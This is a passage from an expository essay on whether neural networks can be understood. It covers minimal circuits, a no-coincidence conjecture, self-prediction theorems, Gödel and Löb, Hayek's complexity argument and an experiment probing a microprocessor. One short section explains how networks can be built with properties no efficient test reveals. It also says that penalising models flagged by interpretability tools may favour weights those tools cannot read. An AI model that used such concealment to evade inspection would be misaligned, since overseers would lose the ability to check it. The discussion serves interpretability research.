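Removing any one of the three terms changes the output for positive x, so the search stops with all three, even though removing the last two together would leave the output unchanged. Hadad and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the guarantee also covers a wide enough range of activations in the parts outside the circuit.

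To look for the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues used groups of parts whose removal breaks the behaviour. Every working circuit must contain at least one part from each such group, so no working circuit can be smaller than the smallest set of parts that does this. Finding that set is an NP-complete problem, but existing programs often solve it quickly. In the network for digits, they looked only at groups of up to three units. There are at most 4,991 of these, compared with about 2.1 billion subsets of all 31 units. In some runs the set they found was itself a working circuit, which proved that no smaller one exists. Finding the smallest circuit is therefore not always hard, at least in small trained networks.

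These networks are tiny by current standards. The digit network has 10,479 weights and biases. The traffic-sign network has more than 260,000 weights in a single layer, but the search only had to choose among its 48 filters. Transformers remain a major challenge for verifiers. Each guarantee also covers only inputs very close to three images, and a list of the 16 units that matter doesn't explain what any of them computes.

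### Must a surprising behaviour have a reason?

All these searches assume that there is something to find. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, proposed a conjecture in 2025 that would support this assumption. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

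The conjecture makes this precise using reversible circuits, logical circuits whose input can always be recovered from the output. Suppose such a circuit turns 30 bits into 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none would is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. For some circuits none do, but there is an obvious reason, as with a circuit that flips every bit and so turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

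The conjecture is that a fast checking program exists that takes a circuit and a hint and behaves as follows:

- For every circuit with no such cases, some reasonably short hint makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

The hint serves as the explanation. It doesn't have to be a proof, because the program may wrongly accept some circuits. If no wrong acceptances were allowed, the conjecture would mean that every puzzle of this kind with no solution has a short proof that it has none, which most computer scientists doubt.

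The evidence for the conjecture is thin. The Alignment Research Center relies mainly on the fact that mathematicians usually find reasons for striking patterns. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are in a sense more common than those that leave 1, and mathematicians can explain roughly why, although their proof depends on unproved assumptions. The group also suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it. The forum post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. These versions make the conjecture easier to refute, because a counterexample to one of them would show that either the conjecture or the extra assumption is false.

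How surprising something is also depends on how many possibilities people consider. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the center, gives the example of a possibility that takes 10 bits to specify and has a 1% chance of happening. There are about a thousand such possibilities, so about ten of them should happen by chance and need no explanation. Training selects one set of weights from a vast number, so some odd properties of a trained network may also be due to chance.

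Reversible circuits are also quite unlike neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a closer test case in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They prove that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if the function each unit applies averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. The usual function, max(0, z), doesn't average to zero because it is never negative, but subtracting about 0.4 from it fixes this. Theorists can calculate how such networks would behave by chance and so tell which behaviours call for an explanation. This lets them test the conjecture on neural networks, but it isn't evidence that the conjecture is true.

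Attempts to estimate how often a model will produce a very rare output provide some practical evidence. If the chance is one in a billion, a million trial runs will almost certainly not produce it. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reported that methods that use a model's internal workings did better than running it many times. Hilton's group has since moved to simpler networks with random weights, where it hopes to show that whatever people can estimate by sampling, they can estimate at least as well from the network's structure.

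Even if the conjecture were true, it would not end opacity, because a short hint can exist without anyone being able to find it. A short hint may also be unreadable. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* allows that an explanation could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person. The center wants explanations that a program can use, for instance to warn that a model is behaving abnormally. If the conjecture were false, a network might do something remarkable for no reason, which is close to what Wolfram expects.

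### Networks that hide something

If standard assumptions about codes hold, cryptographers can build networks with properties that no efficient test will reveal. Each such property has a short explanation, which the builder knows, so these networks don't contradict the no-coincidence conjecture. But they rule out a fast method for interpreting every network, even when researchers have all the weights.

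It is much less clear that this matters for a network nobody designed to conceal anything. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, but with a strong code, a key that is nearly right works no better than one that is completely wrong. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to arrive at such a code by accident. The risk may be greater if developers penalise a model whenever an interpretability tool detects something they dislike, since training could then favour weights that the tool cannot read. Someone who receives a network from a stranger also cannot rule out a hidden property through any amount of testing.

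## Does logic forbid a system from fully knowing itself?

A person examining a network from outside may fail because the search takes too long. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a system examining itself faces a different obstacle, because a complete account of itself would lead to an endless regress or a contradiction. Several theorems support such a claim, but they rule out much less than people often suppose.

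### Descriptions that include themselves

In 1899 the American philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on the ground in England. Since the map shows everything in the country, it must include a smaller map of itself, which includes a smaller one still, and so on forever. If every self-description worked like this, no finite system could hold a complete description of itself.

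The regress arises because a map is a picture, in which each part of the country needs its own part of the map. A description in words can avoid it by using the same text twice, as in this instruction:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Someone who follows the instruction writes the quoted words once without quotation marks and once with them, which reproduces the whole instruction. The quoted part contains only the first half of the instruction, not a copy of itself, and quoting that half produces the second.

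A self-printing program works in the same way. This one is in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name s, with \n standing for a line break. The second line fills in the template with itself and prints the result. Python replaces %r with the template in quotation marks, and %% with a single percent sign. The output is the two lines of the program.

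In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can do far more with its own text than print it. Let f(p, x) be anything a computer can calculate from the text of a program p and an input x. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program e such that, for every input x,

e(x) = f(e, x)

Given a computable function f, we want a program e that calculates f(e, x) on any input x. If f counts the characters in a program, checks it for errors or simulates it, then e does this to itself. To build e, let p[p] be the program p with its own text filled in as its first input. Let q be the program that takes a text p and an input x and calculates f(p[p], x). Then q[q] is the program we want, because running it on x means running q on its own text and x, which calculates f(q[q], x).

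John von Neumann used the same idea in the late 1940s to design a machine that builds a copy of itself. The machine has a builder that follows any description on a tape, a copier that duplicates any tape, and a controller that runs the two in turn. The tape describes these three parts but not itself. It serves as instructions for the builder and as text for the copier to reproduce. Living cells do something similar with DNA, following it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

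A language model probably can't recite its own weights from memory, because the file that holds them is much larger than the amount of data Morris and colleagues estimate a model can memorize. But a larger program that includes the model and can open this file has a complete description of itself. If an interpretability tool works on the weights of other models, the program could run it on its own.

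### A machine that announces its next choice

A system with a complete description of itself can't always predict what it will do. Suppose a machine has to choose left or right, and must first announce which it will choose. The choice can depend on the announcement in only four ways.

| How the machine chooses | Choice after announcing "left" | Choice after announcing "right" | Correct announcements |
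|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | Left | Left | "Left" |
| Always right | Right | Right | "Right" |
| Follows the announcement | Left | Right | Either |
| Defies the announcement | Right | Left | Neither |

The defiant machine can't announce its choice correctly, however fast it is and however much it knows about itself. This is a diagonal argument, because the machine's choice differs from each announcement it could make. It assumes that the machine must announce one of the two options, that the announcement reaches the part that chooses, and that this part reverses it. The argument therefore rules out a method of self-prediction that works for every machine, but not correct self-prediction by the other three machines.

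A user can put a language model in the same position by asking it to write 0 or 1 as a prediction of the next digit it will write, and then to write the other digit. Any model that follows these instructions will get the prediction wrong, as would any person.

A machine built to do the opposite of whatever it announces cannot correctly announce what it will do, but it is not at all opaque. That rule is its whole mechanism, and the machine could explain itself by printing the rule along with its mistaken prediction.

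For any predictor, Kleene's theorem lets a programmer write a program that the predictor gets wrong. Suppose a predictor takes the text of a program and predicts within 1,000 steps whether that program will output "left" or "right". The programmer's program obtains its own text, runs the predictor on it, and outputs the opposite of the prediction. It finishes in slightly more than 1,000 steps. So no predictor can be right about every program that runs longer than the predictor does. Turing's result about whether programs stop, which Rice's theorem relies on, comes from a similar construction.

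A system can't predict its own future by simulating itself step by step either. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, then after 1,000 steps the simulation has only reached step 100, which is already in the system's past, and it falls further behind as it runs. Even a simulation that took one real step for each simulated one would only keep pace with the system. This limit doesn't apply to shortcuts. For example, a program with a counter that stops it at step 1,000 can output its stopping time at the start.

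### Predictions that reach their subject

Philosophers debated these limits because of what they might mean for determinism and free will. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that even in a world of classical physics, a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future states. One reason is that a machine's information about itself goes out of date while the machine processes it. The fictional Tristram Shandy has the same trouble with his autobiography, because he takes about a year to write about one day of his life.

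The British brain scientist Donald MacKay published a different argument in 1960. In it, a scientist knows everything about a person's deterministic brain and predicts that the person will choose porridge for breakfast. If the person came to believe this, their brain would change, and the prediction might no longer hold. The scientist could allow for that change, but the new prediction would then be correct only if the person believed it, so the person could reject it without being mistaken. MacKay concluded that before the choice, no single prediction exists that both the scientist and the person would be right to accept.

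His argument assumes that believing the prediction would change the part of the brain that the prediction depends on. It does not show that a prediction can never allow for its own effects. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) objects to an earlier claim of this kind on the grounds that control engineers already know how to account for such effects.

Suppose, for example, that publishing a forecast of p% voter turnout makes the actual turnout (80 − p/2)%, because people are less likely to vote when they expect others to. A forecast of 60% gives a turnout of 50%, and a forecast of 50% gives 55%, but a forecast of 53.3% is correct. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast of this kind exists whenever the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. The defiant machine has no correct announcement because it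 has no options between left and right.

The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish between prediction by an observer outside the universe and prediction by a system inside it. In a deterministic universe, the outside observer could predict everything, including the mistakes of predictors inside. Suppose a predictor inside has to print its prediction where a machine can read it, and the machine always goes the opposite way. If the predictor prints "left" whenever it can't find a correct answer, the machine will go right. The predictor can work this out too, but if it prints "right", the machine will go left.

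Keeping the prediction secret usually solves the problem, but not always. The philosopher Michael Scriven considered a subject with the same information as the predictor and the same ability to calculate. Such a subject can work out the secret prediction for itself and defy it. The predictor can therefore be sure of success only if it knows something the subject doesn't, or can calculate something the subject can't in time.

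### Observing from inside

Breuer (1995), in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the states, present or future, of a system that includes the observer. For example, suppose a system consists of three switches, and the first two are the observer. The system has eight possible states, but the observer has only four in which to record what it finds. Two states that differ only in the third switch therefore produce the same record.

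The general theorem covers systems with infinitely many states, classical or quantum, with or without chance. It assumes that the observer is only part of the system, and that the rest can differ while the observer's state stays the same. It rules out an exact record of the whole system's present state, but not knowledge of how the system is built, such as the fact that it consists of three switches. In the three-switch example, the observer lacks room for a full record, as in Hayek's argument about capacity. A language model that had to report all its activations at a given moment would face the same problem, since it would need some of them to produce the report.

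*Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* disputes one of Breuer's conclusions about individual quantum measurements, but the dispute hardly matters for a network running on an ordinary computer. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* adds that real observers can still observe many properties perfectly with high probability.

Wolpert generalised the argument to any device that predicts, observes or remembers. He represents a device by its setup, which includes its configuration and the question it has to answer, and its conclusion, which is its final yes-or-no answer. In his terms, a device infers a quantity if, for every possible value of that quantity, someone can set up the device so that it is certain to answer correctly whether the quantity has that value.

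No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would have to correctly answer the question "Is your answer no?", and both possible answers are wrong. This is true however powerful the device is and whether or not the universe is deterministic. Wolpert points out that the device would fail even if someone had put the correct answer into its program beforehand. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) presents a later version of the theory, in which the result does not depend on current physics being right.

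Wolpert also proved that two devices can't infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose that devices A and B could. Then A could be set up to correctly answer "Is B's answer yes?" while B is set up to correctly answer "Is A's answer no?" A's answer would have to match B's, but B's would have to be the opposite of A's, which is a contradiction.

The theorem needs the assumption that setting up A doesn't restrict how anyone could set up B. If it did, the two devices might never be asked these questions together, and mutual inference would be possible. The theorem rules out only guaranteed mutual inference, so two devices could still usually be right about each other. It also allows A to infer B as long as B can't infer A. In Wolpert's framework, no device can infer everything, but for any given quantity, some device can infer it. This is a mathematical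 result and doesn't mean that anyone could build the device.

### What Gödel and Löb proved

Arguments about the limits of self-knowledge often cite Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. The theorems concern formal theories, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference stated so exactly that a computer can check any proof. Gödel coded formulas and proofs as whole numbers, which turned statements about proofs into statements about arithmetic. A theory with enough arithmetic can therefore describe its own axioms and rules in full. Whenever it proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement has a proof.

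With a construction much like a self-printing program, Gödel built a statement G which, in a given theory T, is equivalent to

G has no proof in T

If T proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, and would contradict itself. So if T is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then G has no proof in T. T can carry out this argument as well. It therefore proves

if T is consistent, then G has no proof in T

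If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that G has no proof. That statement is equivalent to G, so T would prove G, which a consistent T can't do. Gödel's second theorem follows: if a theory is consistent, includes enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer can list, it cannot prove its own consistency.

A theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust the theory, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent. Lacking such a proof is therefore less of a loss than it may seem. Another theory may also be able to prove the first one consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, using a principle that arithmetic can't prove.

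In 1955 Martin Löb extended the second theorem to any statement P. If T proves

if P has a proof in T, then P is true

then T already proves P. To see why, suppose that T proves this conditional but not P. Adding "P is false" to T then gives a consistent theory. In the new theory, P is false, so by the conditional P has no proof in T. But to say that P has no proof in T is to say that adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. The new theory would therefore prove its own consistency, which the second theorem forbids.

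A consistent theory can't prove in general that everything it proves is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that this could be a problem for an AI system that rewrites itself. If the system takes only actions that it can prove are safe, it may be unable to approve a successor that uses the same theory, because it can't prove that the successor's proofs are reliable. This limit on self-trust can apply even if the system knows every line of the successor's code.

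### Does incompleteness apply to neural networks?

Two papers from 2026 claim that logic forbids a system from fully knowing itself. In one, Cheng uses Gödel to defend the expert-system argument against the objection that a language model could explain itself even if people can't explain it. Cheng replies that a sufficiently complex formal system "cannot fully describe itself from within".

Logic allows a theory to describe itself in full, and Gödel's proof depends on this, because it is how a theory can contain a statement about its own proofs. For example, the axioms of ordinary arithmetic fit on a page and its rules are well understood, yet it can't prove its own consistency. Consistency means that none of the infinitely many possible proofs reaches a contradiction, and a full description of how the theory works doesn't have to include that fact.

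A trained network isn't a formal theory either. It has no axioms or rules of inference, only arithmetic that turns inputs into outputs. If the sentences a language model writes were treated as its theorems, the resulting theory would be inconsistent, because models contradict themselves from one prompt to another, and Gödel's second theorem would not apply to it. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) traces the idea that a machine is a concrete case of a formal system to the philosopher John Lucas, who used it in 1961 to argue that human minds are not machines.

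A formal theory can also prove most of the facts needed to explain a network. For example, a finite calculation shows that a unit has an activation of 2 on a certain input, and every theory covered by Gödel's theorem can prove the result of any finite calculation. Since a network has only finitely many possible inputs, even a claim about all of them can be checked by a finite calculation, though that calculation may be too long to carry out.

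The other paper, Buono's *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), makes a broader claim. Buono argues that no system with finitely many symbols, rules and starting formulas can produce by itself the theorem that states its own limits, though it could understand the theorem if someone else supplied it. In one proof, he argues that the system would need to contain a representation of itself, which would lead to an infinite series of representations that a finite system cannot hold. This is Royce's regress, and a two-line program that prints its own code shows that it can be avoided.

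Buono's main theorem has stricter conditions, requiring the system to be consistent and able to encode its own parts, as in Gödel's theorems. But a theory that meets Gödel's conditions can prove a statement about its own limits, namely that if it is consistent, then G has no proof in it. It can't prove that G is unprovable without assuming its own consistency, but it can state the limit and show where it comes from.

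Buono also argues that rules for rewriting formulas can't derive facts about the rules themselves. His example is a pair of rules that can add any two given numbers but can't turn a + b into b + a when a and b are unknown. These two rules are too weak to do that, but mathematicians prove that a + b = b + a by adding the principle of induction. Buono replies that every extended system has new limits. Each one does have new unprovable statements like G, but it doesn't follow that any part of the mechanism stays hidden.

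Buono treats a language model with fixed weights as an enormous lookup table with one rule for each possible text. Each rule adds the most likely next token to its text. He concedes that such a system is consistent only within a single run. He also concedes that practical language models probably can't encode their own rules in the way the theorem requires, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

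Buono therefore adds a proof checker such as Lean to the model and applies the theorem to the combination. If the checker is consistent, there will be statements that the combination can neither prove nor disprove. But any mathematician who had to use that checker couldn't prove or disprove them either, because the limit comes from the checker's axioms. The limit has no bearing on what the model's units compute or whether anyone could find out. Buono also accepts that his theorem would apply to human reasoning if it were a system of this kind, so the theorem gives no reason to think that networks know themselves less well than people do.

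### Probabilities instead of guarantees

A system that can't be certain about itself may still assign accurate probabilities to statements about itself. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a method for this, logical induction, which works like a betting market in mathematical statements. A ticket for a statement pays 100 cents if the statement turns out to be true, and the ticket's price, between 0 and 100 cents, serves as the statement's probability. The method adjusts prices every day so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

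The market can include statements about its own prices, such as "Today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If the price were 40 cents, the statement would be true and traders would profit by buying tickets, while at 60 cents it would be false and they would profit by selling. When the market lists a new statement of this kind every day, the prices approach 50 cents. Traders can't exploit a price very slightly above or below 50 because they can't react to arbitrarily small differences.

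Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that the method's estimates of its own current prices become very accurate. The method can't prove that its theory is consistent, but the probability it assigns on day n to the theory having no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer approaches 100% as n grows. These guarantees apply only in the long run, and the method is far too slow to use.

A year earlier, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano had proposed another approach, called a reflective oracle. It answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above some threshold, even if the program consults the oracle. If the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. They proved that such an oracle can exist without contradiction.

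Suppose a program is written to contradict the oracle. It queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with a probability above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, and if the oracle always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong in both cases. The only solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

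No ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does, though programs can approximate one. The 50% forecast is correct but doesn't help anyone guess the output. A program that contradicts predictions less consistently can get more informative answers about itself.

### Outside observers

The theorems rule out a guarantee that a system can fully predict itself, but they don't rule out its knowing its own mechanism. They give even less reason to claim that people can't understand networks, because a person who studies a network is not part of it.

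Cheng anticipates this reply and raises two objections. If a larger system explains a language model, something else has to explain the larger system, which leads to an infinite regress. And if people work together with the model, neither partner can fully explain itself, so the combination can't either. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* describes a similar regress, in which a second observer can check the first but can't fully check itself. But just as a doctor can diagnose a patient without being able to diagnose herself, people can explain a language model even if they are never explained themselves.

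In Wolpert's framework, one device strongly infers another if it can force any setup on the other device and then correctly infer that device's conclusion. Wolpert proved that no two devices can strongly infer each other, whatever their setups. A researcher who can put any yes-or-no question to a network and read its answer strongly infers the network, so the network can't strongly infer the researcher.

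The advantage depends on keeping the model from reacting to predictions about it. Developers train language models on internet text, including papers about language models, so a published prediction about one model may become training data for its successor and might change how the successor behaves. Researchers can prevent this for any one model by saving a copy of its weights. If they also fix the input, the random seed and the order of the arithmetic, the copy will give the same output every time, whatever anyone publishes about it.

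## Can a mind understand something as complex as itself?

People who study a saved copy of a network avoid the paradoxes of self-prediction, but they might still be too simple to understand it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that nothing can fully explain an object as complex as itself. If he was right, people can fully understand a neural network only if they are more complex than the network.

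### Hayek's argument

Hayek's *The Sensory Order* is about how the brain sorts sensations into kinds. *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva, 2015) traces the book to a manuscript Hayek wrote as a law student in 1920 and took up again in 1945. According to *Purposeful behaviour, Expectations, and the Mirage of Social Justice* (Lewis, 2016), Hayek drew on the British psychologist Kenneth Craik for the idea that the brain builds a model of its surroundings and tries out actions in the model before carrying them out. For Hayek, explaining something means building a model of this kind. With a good model, a person can tell which elements of a situation the result depended on and how the result would have differed if one had changed.

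To build a model of anything, the brain must first recognise its parts, which means sorting them into classes. Suppose objects have ten yes-or-no properties, such as being red, round or heavy. A device that responds differently to every combination must distinguish

2¹⁰ = 1,024

classes. With twenty properties, it would have to distinguish more than a million. Hayek measures the complexity of an object by the number of properties in its classification, here 10, and the complexity of the device by the number of classes it can distinguish, here 1,024. On this measure the device is always more complex than what it classifies. Building models requires even more, because the brain must also represent how each part would behave in situations that have not occurred.

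Hayek concludes that an explainer can deal only with objects simpler than itself, so people will never have a complete explanation of how their own brains work. Even a more complex brain that might explain ours could not explain itself. He calls the idea of a mind explaining itself "a logical contradiction". People who study a neural network avoid that contradiction because they are not studying themselves, but his claim about complexity would still apply to them.

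But Hayek gets the gap between 10 and 1,024 by counting different things for the object and the device. A row of ten switches has 1,024 possible settings, so ten switches are enough to record any object in the example. The object and the device are equal whether we count parts, with ten properties and ten switches, or possible states, with 1,024 each. The argument therefore shows only that the device can't be simpler than what it has to record. The device needs a few more parts, not a thousand, to do anything with the record.

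A weaker limit still holds. A brain that used every cell to record the state of another brain would have none left to think about it, much as Breuer's observer with two switches had no room to record the state of all three. A notebook would help, as one of Hayek's own illustrations shows. He imagines a calculating machine that can display numbers up to 999,999,999. It can add 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that give this total, 499,999,999 pairs that give the next total down, and so on. The total number of these sums is exactly 500,000,000², or 250,000,000,000,000,000, which is far too large for the machine to display. But a person can derive it in a few lines, or have the machine calculate it in pieces and write the pieces down.

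A computer with a disk drive can slowly simulate another computer of the same model. Hayek accepts that a machine that reproduced a brain's action and predicted what it would do would in a sense explain the brain. By that standard, the first computer explains the second. He could reply that a computer with a disk is more complex than one without. But then a person with a notebook is more complex than a person without one, and a group is more complex than one of its members, so his limit would not stop either from explaining a single brain.

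People already work together on explanations that are too long for one person. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred mathematicians. Very few people, if any, have ever understood all of it.

Storing a complete description of a system is also neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. A clockmaker understands a clock without tracking its atoms, and a person can have a file of all a network's weights without understanding how the network works.

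Even if Hayek's limit held, it might not prevent people from explaining current networks. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and something like 100 trillion connections between them, which is more than a hundred times as many connections as there are weights in a model with several hundred billion. A connection in the brain is not equivalent to a weight, but on this rough count the brain is more complex than the model.

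### Explanation of the principle

Hayek believed that people could explain the principle on which the brain works, and he considered *The Sensory Order* a sketch of such an explanation. In his view every explanation is partly of this kind, because it covers features that a whole class of things share and never everything about one of them. For example, someone who understands clockwork can say how it turns a pair of hands at constant speeds, but not how fast a particular clock will run or where its hands are now.

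People can usually add missing details to a model by making it more complicated, but sometimes there are too many details to collect. A physicist may know exactly how waves form and travel but be unable to predict the shape of a wave at one spot on the ocean. Hayek considers this a practical limit that people can hope to push back, but he considers the limit on explaining the brain absolute. According to *Beyond Complexity* (2011), readers commonly see the absolute limit as support for Hayek's social philosophy, in which he opposed the belief that people can design a society by reason alone.

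He also denies that people could get around the limit by explaining one mental process at a time. He argues that a mental process is what it is because of its relations to all the others, so fully explaining one would require fully explaining the rest. Networks don't always seem to be like this. Gao and colleagues, for example, explained how a small model chooses a closing quotation mark without explaining the rest of the model. Behaviours of large models may be much more entangled, but researchers have to find out how much by experiment.

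Much of what people know about language models is how they work in general, such as how gradient descent sets the weights and how attention heads copy information from one position to another. This knowledge applies to nearly every language model, so it can't explain why one of them gave a particular wrong answer.

### Pugh's remark and McGinn's closure

According to Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes*, the physicist Emerson Pugh remarked around 1938 that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The blog post *Cognitive Closure* (2008) presents this remark alongside Hayek's similar argument.

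Pugh's remark is true of some brains, such as a worm's, which is simple but which the worm does not understand. But the remark implies a limit for every brain only if the ability to understand always lags behind complexity, and it might catch up. Von Neumann suggested that the ability to build does catch up. Machines below a certain complexity, he thought, can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build copies of themselves or something more complex. Nobody has shown whether understanding has a similar threshold.

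The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 for a limit on human understanding that does not depend on complexity. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never produce the one needed to grasp that property. A monkey, for example, cannot form the concept of an electron, though electrons are not supernatural. McGinn thinks people are closed in this way to whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. Introspection acquaints us with consciousness but not with the brain, and examining the brain never acquaints us with consciousness, so he concludes that neither can lead us to a concept that links the two.

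McGinn's argument about consciousness doesn't easily apply to networks, because researchers can observe every step of the calculation that leads a model to answer "Bern". His general idea of cognitive closure is harder to dismiss, since networks might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn that monkeys can't even understand questions about electrons, whereas people do understand the questions they supposedly can't answer. This makes closure seem less likely, but a person can understand a question and still be unable to understand its answer.

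### A worm and a microprocessor

Relative complexity alone does not decide how well people understand a system. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells and several thousand connections between them. Biologists can explain some of the worm's behaviour, such as how it backs away from a touch on the head, but after forty years they still cannot explain all of it.

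One reason is that the map does not show how strong the connections are or whether they excite or inhibit, and it omits chemical signals that travel between cells with no direct connection. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to stimulate the worm's nerve cells one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals often did not spread as one would predict from the wiring.

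Engineers, however, understand chips with far more parts. Intel's i9-9900K processor has more than 3 billion transistors, according to *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020), or about ten million for every nerve cell in the worm. People understand such chips because engineers built them in layers. A few transistors make a logic gate, a few gates make a circuit that adds two binary digits, and a row of these circuits adds longer numbers.

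An engineer can understand a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers without studying all 65,536 possible sums. The engineer only has to understand the circuit for one column, which receives two digits and a carry and so has eight cases, and know that each column passes its carry to the next. The engineer can then forget about the transistors and treat the whole circuit as a single part, an adder, in a larger design.

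Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether standard methods from brain research could recover these layers from data. They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and early game consoles. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, accurately enough for a simulation of the chip to run video games. Jonas and Kording studied the simulation, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

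They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of 1,560 others kept all three games from starting. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding digits, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Other methods gave results that were just as misleading or not very informative.

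| Method | Result | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five shown as examples have no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
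| Test which regions' past activity helps to predict others | The registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results | This is right, but in one game the method missed the influence in the other direction |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | These signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

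Jonas and Kording found plenty of structure but nothing like the account of a processor that engineering students learn. More data would not have helped, since they already had a record of every transistor. They acknowledge that the simulation was too slow to play the games, so they could study only how the games start. They also suggest that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and they warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. Their experiment shows that some methods fail on a system that people understand very well, so if those methods fail on another system, that is poor evidence that nobody can understand it.

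*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) discusses an older version of the puzzle, in which the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. The biologist removes a part from each of a hundred radios and records what goes wrong, while an engineer comes to understand the radio by tracing the connections and drawing a circuit diagram. Jonas and Kording also had a complete wiring diagram, but it is useful mainly to people who already know concepts such as "logic gate" and "adder" and can look for them.

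Interpretability researchers also remove single parts of networks and look for the inputs that activate single units, so they could easily mistake a general-purpose part for one specific to a task, as with the Donkey Kong transistors. They can reduce this risk by choosing inputs that isolate one operation and by copying activations from one run into another. But they can't count on finding neat levels of organization like those of a chip, because gradient descent can lower the loss without dividing the network into reusable parts. How well people can understand a large network may therefore depend more on whether it has such parts than on whether it is more complex than a brain.

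### Machines that explain machines

Hayek thought people might get around his limit with a machine. If they knew the principle on which the brain works, they might be able to build a device that reproduces a brain's action and predicts what that brain will do. He compared this to a calculating machine. Nobody knows its answer to a new problem beforehand, but people know the answer will follow the principles they built into it.

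AI systems might now do this for neural networks, and some people ask why humans should look for a theory of deep learning if AI will understand itself first. Simon and colleagues give three replies. They say theory is already useful and expect it to become more so in the near term. They think AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly and in isolation, and expect human scientists working with AI to make the main advances for some time. They also argue that safety requires some human oversight, unless people trust AI systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can read would help with that oversight.

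Only their forecast about human scientists contradicts the claim that AI will find a theory of deep learning first. They made it in April 2026, and it has looked less secure since September, when OpenAI announced that an AI system had proved a famous result about fluids. But that problem was precisely stated, and a computer could check the answer. No one has stated exactly what a theory of deep learning must prove, so people would have to judge whether a proposed theory explained what they wanted to know. Even if an AI system found the theory, their point about oversight would still give people a reason to learn it, though not to discover it themselves.

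An AI that explains a neural network need not be larger than that network if it works on one unit at a time and keeps notes. If only a larger model could explain a smaller one, the largest model would always go unexplained, as in Hayek's series of ever more complex brains. The explainer may even be the same model as the one it studies, and a model can also report on itself directly. People can use the explanations without understanding the explainer if they can test them.

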